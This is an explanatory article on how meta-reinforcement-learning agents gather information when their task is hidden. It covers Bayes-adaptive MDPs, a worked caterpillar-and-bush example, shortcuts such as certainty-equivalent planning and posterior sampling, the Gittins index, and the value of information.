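# How agents trained across many tasks learn to gather information when the task is hidden

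## What does it mean for an agent's task to be hidden?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. An ordinary agent practises a single task until it does it well. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one agent across many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a little experience. The agent isn't told which task it faces, so it must work that out from the results of its actions. Some actions reveal more about the task than others, and the agent can earn more reward by taking those first. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trace this problem to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who wrote in 1960 about controllers that must steer a system while estimating its condition.

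### A task with nothing hidden

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring it one, and, when the battery is low, recharging. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, searching on a low battery may leave it low or run it flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

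"Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything from the past that affects the future. If the battery is low, for example, it does not matter how it got that way. A policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions, can therefore be a table that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Often the sum gives less weight to later rewards, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

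G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step counts in full, and a can collected ten steps ahead counts 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The horizon is the number of steps the agent has. Both γ and the horizon matter a good deal to an agent that could learn something, because it can use information only after the action that obtains it. Anything the robot learns on its last step comes too late to use.

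If the agent knows all these probabilities and rewards from the start, it can calculate the best policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between planning and learning with an online shop that suggests products to its customers. The retailer has a planning problem if it knows how likely each customer is to respond to each suggestion. Otherwise, it has to learn the responses while trying to make sales, so it uses each suggestion both to sell a product and to gather information.

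### What can be hidden

Suppose the robot is now in an office where it has never worked. It may not know what earns reward, how the world responds to its actions, or both. For example, this office might give a reward for bottles but not for cans, and the robot may not know how quickly a search drains its battery on these floors.

The difference can change which action is best. Suppose a completed search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one (the textbook leaves these as symbols), and the robot has a low battery and one step left. In an office where a search on low battery succeeds nine times in ten, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so searching is better than waiting. In an office where it succeeds only half the time, its expected reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so waiting is better, even though the battery gauge reads the same in both offices.

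*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tasks in a family commonly share their states and actions and differ in rewards, transitions or starting states. In one example, the agent must reach a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. Only the position of the goal changes between tasks, so only the reward is hidden. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the opposite case, a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The agent knows that it should finish fast but has to discover how the car will behave in the bends.

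"Hidden" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The agent may have met thousands of tasks of the same family in training, and it may be well adapted to how often each kind comes up. What it lacks is the identity of the present one. (In multi-task reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, the agent receives a description of the task along with its other inputs, and this difficulty disappears.)

When the task is hidden, the table of states and actions is no longer enough. Two robots with equally low batteries should act differently if one has already needed three rescues in this office and the other none. Beck and colleagues model this as a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The unseen part is the identity of the task, which stays fixed while the agent works on it. The best policy therefore has to depend on what the agent has seen and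 done, or on an adequate summary of that history. One such summary is the agent's belief, its probabilities over the possible tasks given its observations so far. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how adding the belief to the state gives a new decision problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which learning is part of what the agent plans.

### Updating a belief

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for watching a belief change. It is named after a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". There is a single state, each action pulls one arm, and each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the gambler does not know.

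Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained networks on several families of bandits, one of which contains two tasks. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.75 and arm 2 with probability 0.25. Task B swaps these probabilities. Each task is equally likely, so the agent's starting belief, called the prior, is 0.5 for task A.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 and wins. Bayes' rule weights each task by how probable it made that result:

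P(A given a win) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

The new figure, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next pull. A second win on arm 1 raises it to 0.9. A loss instead would return it to 0.5, because wins and losses are equally strong evidence in this family.

| Results so far on arm 1 | Belief in task A | Chance that arm 1 pays on the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
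| One win | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Two wins | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Certainty about task A | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last row separates two sources of uncertainty that look alike to the agent. Uncertainty about which task it faces shrinks as results come in and nearly disappears after enough pulls, but the randomness of each pull remains. Even an agent that is certain it faces task A and always chooses the better arm gets nothing a quarter of the time, and further observation can't improve that. The agent therefore has a reason to gather information only when it is uncertain about the task.

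But the doubt shrinks more slowly when the payouts depend more on luck. Wang and colleagues also used an easy version of the bandit, with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a hard one with 0.6 and 0.4. A single win on arm 1 moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 in the easy version and only to 0.6 in the hard one.

### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief, and explores when it takes a different action for the information it may reveal. The two conflict whenever the informative action is not the one with the highest expected reward, because the agent can use each step for only one of them.

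Gathering information and earning reward do not always conflict. In the two-task bandit, both arms are equally informative, so the agent can pull whichever looks better and still learn as fast as the problem allows. Wang and colleagues therefore built another bandit in which the agent must give up immediate reward to get information. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good arm. For example, a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the good one.

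On the first pull, the eleventh arm is the worst choice, with an average reward of 0.55 against 1.4 for an arm picked at random from the other ten. But pulling it once reveals the good arm, and an agent that then pulls the good arm four times collects 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others one after another, staying with the good one if it finds it, averages 11. With only one pull left, picking at random from the other ten is better, because the agent would have no chance to use what the eleventh arm revealed.

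The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm on every pull after that, without any separate reward for curiosity. Likewise, in Bayesian theory, reducing uncertainty has value only through the future reward it may bring, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### Two loops of learning

Meta-RL produces this behavior through two learning processes, one inside the other. In the outer loop, the training program draws a task from the task distribution (how likely each task is to come up), lets the agent work on it, and then adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward it earns across tasks. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into actions. This outer loop is slow and takes a great many tasks. The inner loop is the agent's adaptation while it works on a single task.

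In the design that Duan and colleagues introduced, the agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At every step it receives the current state of the environment, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. Its weights stay fixed during a task, so the inner loop changes only the internal state, which must hold whatever the agent has learned about that task.

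Wang and colleagues tested whether a network can do this kind of learning without changing its weights. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, this time with unrelated payout probabilities, then switched off weight updates and gave it 300 new bandits. It still adapted to each one, and lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance, so it was evidently using its record of past rewards to choose the next arm.

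Other methods also change the agent's weights in the inner loop. The best known is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that a few steps of ordinary training can adapt to any task in the family. Beck and colleagues point out that MAML must collect whole attempts before updating anything. A memory can change after a single observation, so memory-based agents are better for studying information gathering step by step.

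The outer loop also supplies the prior, because the network learns how probable each task is from its training tasks. These probabilities can be wrong for later tasks. Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits with linked arms, where a win on one arm is evidence that the other is less likely to win. When tested on bandits with unrelated arms, these networks did worse than a network trained on unrelated arms.

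### Episodes and trials

An episode is one attempt at a task, such as one run through a maze. A trial, as Duan and colleagues define it, is the whole series of episodes that the agent gets on the same task. At the end of an episode the environment goes back to a starting position and the agent keeps its memory. At the end of a trial the memory is wiped and a new task begins. (Usage varies. Wang and colleagues call a full bandit problem an episode and a single pull a trial, and some authors use "trial" for what others call an episode.)

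The distinction matters because the outer loop in Duan and colleagues' method maximizes the return over the whole trial, so a slow first episode can be worthwhile if it makes the later ones quicker. Some applications go further and leave the early episodes out of the return entirely. Beck and colleagues note that agents trained this way can take more risks while exploring.

Duan and colleagues' maze experiment shows the effect. The agent had two episodes in a small maze it had never seen, with a reward for reaching a target and a small penalty for every step. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the second. In the best training run, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second path was no longer than the first. However, the agent occasionally forgot where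 the target had been and searched for it again.

The eleven-armed bandit suggests that the information gathering an agent learns in this way is limited partly by what the agent gives up to make a probe (an action taken at least partly for what it reveals) and by the number of steps left. The maze suggests that the quality of the training matters too. Beck and colleagues' example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in closed cabinets and the utensils in drawers, raises a further question. Opening a cabinet shows the robot what is inside and also puts any pots there within reach. When does the best way to learn about a task include gaining access or resources that the agent did not have before, and do trained agents learn to seek them?

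## What would a Bayes-optimal agent do when it does not know its task?

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its expected return over the tasks it might face, weighting each task by its probability and counting any reward it loses while learning. An agent that already knew its task would usually earn more because it would have nothing to find out. The Bayes-optimal agent gives up time and reward for information only when it expects the information to increase its later reward by at least as much as it loses. It can work out when to do this with the ordinary method for solving an MDP, provided that the state includes its belief about the task.

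### Adding the belief to the state

Each state in a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) combines the physical state, such as the charge in the can-collecting robot's battery, with what the agent has learned so far. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) represents what the agent has learned as the whole history of states, actions and rewards. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh) uses the agent's belief instead, and calls the pair of physical state and belief a hyperstate. The choice doesn't change the best behavior, because the belief keeps all the information in the history about which task the agent faces.

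The actions and the discount factor γ are the same as in the underlying tasks. The rewards and transitions are averages over the tasks, weighted by the current belief. If b(M) is the probability that the agent gives to task M, then taking action a in physical state s has the expected reward

R(s, b, a) = Σ b(M) × R_M(s, a)

and leads to next state s′ and reward r with probability

P(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σ b(M) × P_M(s′, r | s, a)

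where both sums run over all the possible tasks. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief b′:

b′(M) = b(M) × P_M(s′, r | s, a) / P(s′, r | s, b, a)

The value V of a hyperstate is the highest expected return available from it. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) ]

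The sum runs over the possible next states and rewards. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the b. The b′ at the end makes learning part of the plan, because the value of the next state depends on what the agent will know when it gets there.

The two-task bandit shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the agent has two pulls and no discounting. Its first pull has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever arm it chooses. If it pulls arm 1 and wins, the same arm will give a reward on the second pull with probability 0.625, as calculated earlier. If it loses, arm 2 will give a reward with that probability. The expected total is therefore 1.125, compared with 1.0 for an agent that ignores the first result.

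### Where the idea came from

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, set out this construction for control engineering. They combined the physical state with an "information pattern", a probability distribution describing what the controller knows, and wrote a recurrence equation for the pair. The value then depends on an entire distribution, which is too much to tabulate, so they looked for cases where a few numbers could represent it.

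In their worked example, a controller tries to hold a quantity near zero while random pushes of size 1 disturb it. Each step brings a push with the same unknown probability. The controller only needs to track m, the number of past steps with a push, and n, the number without one. If every probability was equally likely at the start, the chance of a push on the next step is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so three pushes in four steps make it 4/6, or about 0.67. The hyperstate therefore consists of the current level, m and n. But this controller never has to explore, because it can tell whether a push has occurred no matter what it does, so it learns at the same rate under every policy.

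Others soon applied Bayesian methods to MDPs. Silver's MIT thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), dropped the usual assumption that the decision-maker knows these quantities exactly. The book later writers cite is Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which also began as an MIT thesis. Kurano cited Martin as a source for the Bayesian analysis in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter* (1972), and Lidayan and colleagues trace the BAMDP to Martin and to Bellman and Kalaba.

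In the dissertation *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) defined an optimal learning strategy relative to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to encounter. In meta-RL, this is the task distribution.

### Why the agent needs no reward for curiosity

Designers of reinforcement learning programs often add a bonus for seeing something new or surprising. Lidayan and colleagues argue that these bonuses are popular because common algorithms do not account for the value of information. A Bayes-optimal agent already does. If a probe would let it choose better later, V(s′, b′) already includes that benefit, and a bonus would count it twice.

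A bonus can also reward the wrong information. Lidayan and colleagues built a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a "noisy TV" near the start, where one action moved the agent at random between two states. They trained an agent that earned a bonus whenever it mispredicted the next state. Half of its predictions about the TV were wrong however long it watched, so it kept earning the bonus there. When the bonus was large enough, the agent reliably settled on watching the TV and collected almost none of the real reward.

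A Bayes-optimal agent would walk past the screen. Even if it learned something about the screen by watching, that knowledge would not change any of its later choices, so watching would not increase its expected future reward.

### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the theory with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 at every step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush takes one step and gives a reward of -5. In one possible task, which has probability 0.1, eating at the bush gives 150 at every step. In the other, which has probability 0.9, it always gives 0. The bush is unlikely to be the better food because butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area.

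The caterpillar can't tell the tasks apart while it stays at the weed, since the weed gives 21 in both. One bite of the bush is enough to learn which task it is in. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so eating at the weed forever is worth 21 × 20 = 420.

Now suppose it goes to the bush and takes a bite.

1. If there is food, it stays. The return from the first bite onward is 150 × 20 = 3,000.
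2. If there is none, the bite gives 0, the walk back costs 5 one step later, and the caterpillar eats at the weed from the step after that. From the first bite onward this is worth 0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374.
3. The average over the two tasks is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374, or about 637.
4. The walk to the bush costs 5 and delays everything by a step, so the whole plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

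The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore inspects the bush, although nine times in ten it will wish it had not:

| | Bush has food (0.1) | Bush is empty (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the weed | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Inspect the bush, then choose | 2,845 | 351 | 600 |

The caterpillar loses about 69 if the bush is empty and gains 2,425 if it is full. Most of that gain comes later, so the result depends on γ. If γ is low enough, the weed is the better choice, as the next section shows, and a Bayes-optimal caterpillar may spend its whole life beside a full bush without learning that it has food.

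### Planning as if the belief were final

Solving the equation over hyperstates is hard, and a natural shortcut is to plan as if the agent will learn nothing more. A certainty-equivalent planner looks for the single policy with the highest average return under its current belief, takes that policy's next action, updates the belief from what it observes, and plans again in the same way.

The planner considers only fixed policies, each of which gives one action at the weed and one at the bush. Lidayan and colleagues calculate the value of these policies to the caterpillar. Going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth −5 + 0.1 × 150 × 0.95 × 20 = 280. Moving back and forth forever is worth −100, and eating at the weed is worth 420. The plan worth 600 is not among these policies, because its action at the bush depends on what the first bite reveals. The planner therefore stays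 at the weed, and because it learns nothing there, it makes the same choice on every later step.

The error is easiest to see if the caterpillar starts at the bush. Under its current belief, the best fixed rule from the bush is to return to the weed, which is worth −5 + 0.95 × 420 = 394. The planner therefore values a bite of the bush as if it would leave afterwards even if the bite gave a reward of 150, which makes the bite worth 0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394, or about 389. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, but their terms add up to 389.) In fact, it would update its belief after the bite and stay if it found food, so the bite is worth 637.

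Engineers knew of this weakness by the 1960s. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, quote a 1965 technical report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who warned that under this method a very good policy that looks bad at the start may never be tried. Control theorists describe this as a problem of identifiability. Under the agent's own actions, the true and false models can predict exactly the same observations, as the two tasks do for a caterpillar on the weed, and then no amount of experience corrects the mistake.

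The shortcut does no harm in the two-task bandit, where the arm that looks better is also the right one to pull. It fails when the agent can learn only by choosing an option that looks worse. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many standard algorithms, including policy gradients and Q-learning, behave roughly like certainty-equivalent planners, and that programmers compensate by adding random actions or bonuses.

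### Acting on a guess about the task

Posterior sampling is another shortcut. The agent draws one task at random from its belief, works out the best policy for that task, and follows it. Later it updates its belief and draws again. For each draw, the agent only has to solve an ordinary MDP, which is far easier than solving a BAMDP. Because it still draws unlikely tasks occasionally, it does not get stuck as the certainty-equivalent planner does.

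Lidayan and colleagues do not apply posterior sampling to the caterpillar, but their numbers are enough to work it out. On the weed, the caterpillar draws "the bush is empty" with probability 0.9 and eats, or "the bush has food" with probability 0.1 and sets off. Suppose that it keeps the second guess until it has taken a bite. Its return W then satisfies

W = 0.9 × (21 + 0.95 × W) + 0.1 × 600

which gives W ≈ 544. This is much better than 420 but short of the optimal 600. The caterpillar loses the difference by waiting. On average it eats nine times at the weed before it sets out, and it has a 35% chance of still being there after ten draws. None of those meals tells it anything about the bush, so if the trip is worth making at all, it is worth making at once.

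The result is worse if the caterpillar draws a new task at every step. When it arrives at the bush, it draws "empty" nine times in ten and walks home without taking a bite. Each of these trips costs 10 in movement and two meals at the weed, and it reveals nothing. If B is the return from arriving at the bush with no new information, then

W = 0.9 × (21 + 0.95 × W) + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.95 × B)

B = 0.9 × (−5 + 0.95 × W) + 0.1 × 637

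and W comes to about 377, less than the caterpillar would get by never leaving the weed. This is a good reason for keeping each guess for a while. Arumugam and Singh describe a method published by Strens in 2000 that updates the agent's knowledge only once per episode, and later researchers have analyzed this type of approximation and extended it to neural networks.

Even if the agent keeps its guess, posterior sampling has a deeper limitation, which is that it explores in proportion to how likely a task is and ignores how much reward the agent could gain or lose. On any draw, the caterpillar sets off with probability 0.1 because that is the probability of food. It would still do so with probability 0.1 if the bush gave a reward of 1,500 per step, although waiting would then forgo far more reward.

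Posterior sampling also never takes an action that is useful only for the information it gives. In the eleven-armed bandit, one arm identifies the good arm but is not the best arm in any of the ten possible tasks. Posterior sampling always acts as if it knew the task, so it never pulls that arm and earns only about half as much as the best strategy.

### The Gittins index

For one large family of bandits, the Bayes-optimal choice is within reach of calculation. J. C. Gittins and D. Jones showed in the 1970s that the agent can give each arm a single number, now called the Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest. Duff and Barto define the index as the best ratio that an arm can offer between reward and time:

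index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

A stopping rule specifies when the agent stops pulling the arm, based on the rewards the arm has given so far. The index includes the benefit of learning because the agent can drop a bad arm early and keep pulling a good one.

Suppose the caterpillar could switch plants with no loss of energy or time, so that the weed and the bush were two arms. The weed always yields 21 a step, so its index is 21. For the bush, the best rule is to take one bite and stop if it gives nothing. The expected discounted reward is 0.1 × 3,000 = 300. The discounted time is 20 if there is food and 1 if there is not, so its expected value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Dividing the reward by the time gives an index of about 103. The bush yields only 15 a step on average, but being able to try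 it and leave makes it as attractive as a plant certain to yield 103. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, presents this comparison of an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one as the basic idea behind the method.

The index saves a lot of computation. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), where the arms are medical treatments, working backward over all possible results is too slow for most real trials with more than two treatments. Each treatment's index depends only on that treatment, so one table of values works for any number of treatments.

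But the theorem assumes that the agent pulls one arm at a time and that the other arms do not change in the meantime. It also assumes that later rewards lose value by the same factor at every step, with no fixed end, and that learning about one arm reveals nothing about the others. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* expresses this last condition as a prior that is a product of separate priors, one for each arm. A more recent paper, *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023), relaxes this condition and proves that the index strategy remains optimal for some arms whose rewards are not independent.

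Many problems with a hidden task don't meet these conditions. The eleven-armed bandit ends at a fixed time, and its eleventh arm is useful only for what it reveals about the other ten. Taken alone, that arm has an index of at most 1, while each of the others has an index of at least 1.4, so an agent following the index would never start with the eleventh arm. The real caterpillar problem is not a bandit either, because the caterpillar has a location and moving takes effort. According to the 2025 tutorial, the bandit theorist Tor Lattimore called the setting of the Gittins index the "miraculous case", in contrast to more general problems where the optimal policy is intractable.

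### Why exact solutions are out of reach in general

The problem is the number of hyperstates. Duff and Barto give the example of twenty flips divided between two coins of unknown bias. With two choices and two results at each flip, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. But the order of the flips does not matter, so the agent needs only the number of heads and tails for each coin. After twenty flips, there are 1,771 possible combinations of these counts. Bellman and Kalaba were looking for this kind of compression.

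A task with physical states needs separate counts for every action in every state, and the counts multiply quickly. Bellman called this the problem of the expanding grid. Duff and Barto write that, in general, the number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the horizon.

Arumugam and Singh (NeurIPS 2022) asked how much of the difficulty remains under much more favorable assumptions. Their agent has complete knowledge of every task on a finite list and only has to find out which one it has. Its beliefs still vary continuously, so Arumugam and Singh round each belief to the nearest point on a grid. The computation needed to solve the Bellman equation then grows with the product of the numbers of hyperstates, actions, physical states, tasks and steps.

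In a problem with 100 physical states, 4 actions, 10 tasks and 100 steps, solving one task by itself takes about 4 million operations. If the agent's belief gives each task a probability in multiples of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible beliefs, and solving the BAMDP takes about 3.7 trillion operations. With multiples of 0.01, there are about 4.3 trillion beliefs, and solving it takes about 10²⁰ operations. Even a simple video game has far more than 100 physical states.

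Arumugam and Singh then consider how the problem becomes easier once the agent is certain of its task. From then on, the agent can follow the ordinary best policy for that task and no longer needs to plan over beliefs. They define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is guaranteed to know its task, whatever policy it has followed. If this horizon is 10 steps out of 100, planning takes about a tenth of the computation, which in the example is still around 10¹⁹ operations.

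The definition is also very demanding because it covers every policy, including bad ones. The caterpillar could identify its task in two steps, by walking to the bush and taking a bite. But it could also sit on the weed forever, so its information horizon is infinite. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that considering every policy may be too strict, and suggest restricting the definition to smaller classes of policies.

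Their other remedy is to merge similar beliefs and plan over the smaller set. They prove that if every belief lies within a distance δ of the one that replaces it, the resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² over H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 over 100 steps requires δ of about 0.00000025, and a grid that fine is far larger than the ones above. The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case.

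Practical methods therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. According to Arumugam and Singh, most of them ignore the agent's state of knowledge, update it only occasionally, or estimate its effect by random sampling. Duff and Barto instead proposed using the Gittins index. At each step, their method treats each available action as a bandit arm, follows the certainty-equivalent policy until the agent returns to its current state, and compares the indices of these round trips. They reported no experimental results.

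Duff's dissertation instead kept the full Bayesian problem and approximated the solution. Duff simulated many runs, used them to adjust the parameters of an approximate policy, and reported better performance than simple heuristics achieved. Meta-RL applies the same idea with many more parameters when it trains a recurrent network on tasks drawn from a distribution. How close such networks come to the Bayes-optimal agent has to be tested by experiment.

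## How much is information worth, and when does an optimal agent stop seeking it?

A Bayes-optimal agent does not need to estimate the value of information separately, because the value of each hyperstate already includes it. Calculating it separately shows the most reward the agent should give up to learn about its task, and why an optimal agent often stops gathering information before it is sure what the task is, and sometimes gathers none.

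### Samples and perfect information

Lidayan and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Howard's work on decision theory in 1966. The value of a piece of evidence is the difference between two expected returns:

value of information = (expected return if the agent sees the evidence before choosing) − (expected return if it chooses without the evidence)

In the bandit with two equally likely tasks, the better arm wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent with one pull left and no evidence about its task wins with probability 0.5 whichever arm it chooses. If it were told the task, it would win with probability 0.75, so perfect information is worth 0.25. No other evidence about the task can be worth more, because an agent that knows its task has nothing left to learn about it.

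A sample is evidence that leaves some doubt. If the agent could watch one pull of arm 1 without using up its own pull, it would choose the arm that the result favored and win with probability 0.625, so this sample is worth 0.125. Watching a second pull adds nothing. If the two results agree, the agent makes the same choice it would have made after the first, and if they disagree, its belief returns to 0.5 and both arms are equally good. A third pull raises the total value to about 0.172. The value of several pieces of evidence is therefore not the sum of their separate values.

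Perfect information is worth more to the caterpillar, which can eat at its weed for 21 a step or inspect a bush that has a 10% chance of giving 150. It would go to the bush and earn 2,845 if told there was food there, and stay at the weed and earn 420 if told there was none. The average is 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 420 = 662.5, which is 242.5 more than the 420 it gets by staying at the weed without any information.

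If the caterpillar inspects the bush itself, its return rises by only 180, to 600. That is 62.5 less than if an informant told it about the bush, because nine times in ten the trip is wasted and loses about 69.4. The caterpillar should therefore give up at most 242.5 for the informant's answer if it has no way to inspect the bush, and at most 62.5 if it can.

### Why free information does not hurt on average

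The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched an earlier version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

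The proof is short. Let U(a | e) be the expected return of action a after the agent has seen result e, and let P(e) be the probability of that result. Then

Σ P(e) × [max over a of U(a | e)] ≥ max over a of [Σ P(e) × U(a | e)]

where both sums run over the possible results. On the left, the agent sees the result and then chooses the best action for it. On the right, it has to choose one action for all results, which is what an agent without the evidence does. Whatever the best single action is, the agent on the left can still take it after every result, so it does at least as well. It does strictly better if some possible result would lead it to act differently. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set one tax regime for the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The second policy raises at least as much total income, because the government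 could always choose the same regime everywhere.

The guarantee covers the average over results, so a particular result can still lower the agent's expected return. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information an agent has already gained as the change in its best expected return from where it now stands. By this measure, a bite that finds no food has negative value, because a caterpillar at the bush expects 637 before it bites and 394 after it finds nothing. If it finds food, it expects 3,000, and the probability-weighted average of the two results is about 655, which is more than the 637 it expected before biting.

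Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. Almost no probe by a reinforcement learning agent meets this condition, because each probe takes at least one step. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

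The agent must also expect to use the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason to refuse an experiment because he believes his captor will make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows. The evidence can be uncertain, however. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers observations which change the agent's probabilities without establishing anything for certain, and then generalizes it. It is enough that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) uses a general form of Good's result as the basis for markets in which buyers inspect information before deciding whether to pay for it.

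Ahmed and Salow dispute a less obvious assumption, that people can always tell what evidence they have. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbors, but the person looking can't tell exactly which three these are. Suppose that a bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if correct. Without looking, a person gives each a 50% chance and declines both bets. If the true position is odd, both neighbors are even, and vice versa, so after looking the person gives the wrong answer a 67% chance, bets on it and loses 60 cents. Ahmed and Salow concede that looking would help if the glance left most of the person's confidence on the middle position. The problem does not arise for the agents in the bandits above, which observe the exact reward from each pull.

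Good's result also depends on the theory of choice. Evidential decision theory judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world, including things the action does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, a subject can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box holding $1,000. A psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if a test predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the subject would take both. Skyrms lets the subject look inside the closed box for free before choosing. A subject who follows evidential theory expects to take both boxes after looking, whatever is inside, and declines to look because taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

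Free information can hurt an agent when other people respond to what it knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) analyzes games in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver then acts on it. With as few as three possible states, three actions and two messages, learning something beforehand may leave the receiver worse off. In one example, once the receiver is sure enough that two of the possible states are false, it can no longer learn anything useful from the sender's messages.

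None of these exceptions applies to a standard hidden task, where the rules stay fixed and do not depend on the agent's beliefs. But the proof averages over the agent's own prior. If the agent's training tasks are not representative of the ones it later meets, it may misinterpret a free observation and so lose reward.

### When one source of evidence is better than another

David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one source of evidence is at least as valuable as another, for every prior and every possible decision, exactly when the other is a garbled copy of it. A source is a garbled copy if someone could produce it by adding noise to the better one without knowing anything more about the task. Suppose that the agent watches a pull of arm 1 on a screen that reports the wrong result one time in five. The free sample is then worth 0.075 instead of 0.125, and no change in the rewards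 could make the faulty screen more valuable than the accurate one. But many sources can't be ranked this way. If one source reveals whether a number from 1 to 4 is odd or even and another reveals whether it is above 2, neither is a garbled copy of the other, and which is more valuable depends on whether the agent is betting on the number's parity or its size.

### Novelty and value

Measures of novelty don't account for whether information improves a decision. Suppose each bandit comes with one of a thousand equally common wallpapers, unrelated to the arms' rewards. Identifying the wallpaper provides about ten bits of information but has no value. Learning which of two equally likely arms is better provides only one bit, yet it is worth 0.25 on every remaining pull.

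The noisy television is a more extreme case, because there is nothing to learn from it. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent with a bonus for prediction errors. When it was one state past the television, the agent estimated that going back was worth more than continuing toward the real reward. By contrast, they note that exploring an empty part of a maze can be valuable even if it contains nothing surprising, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

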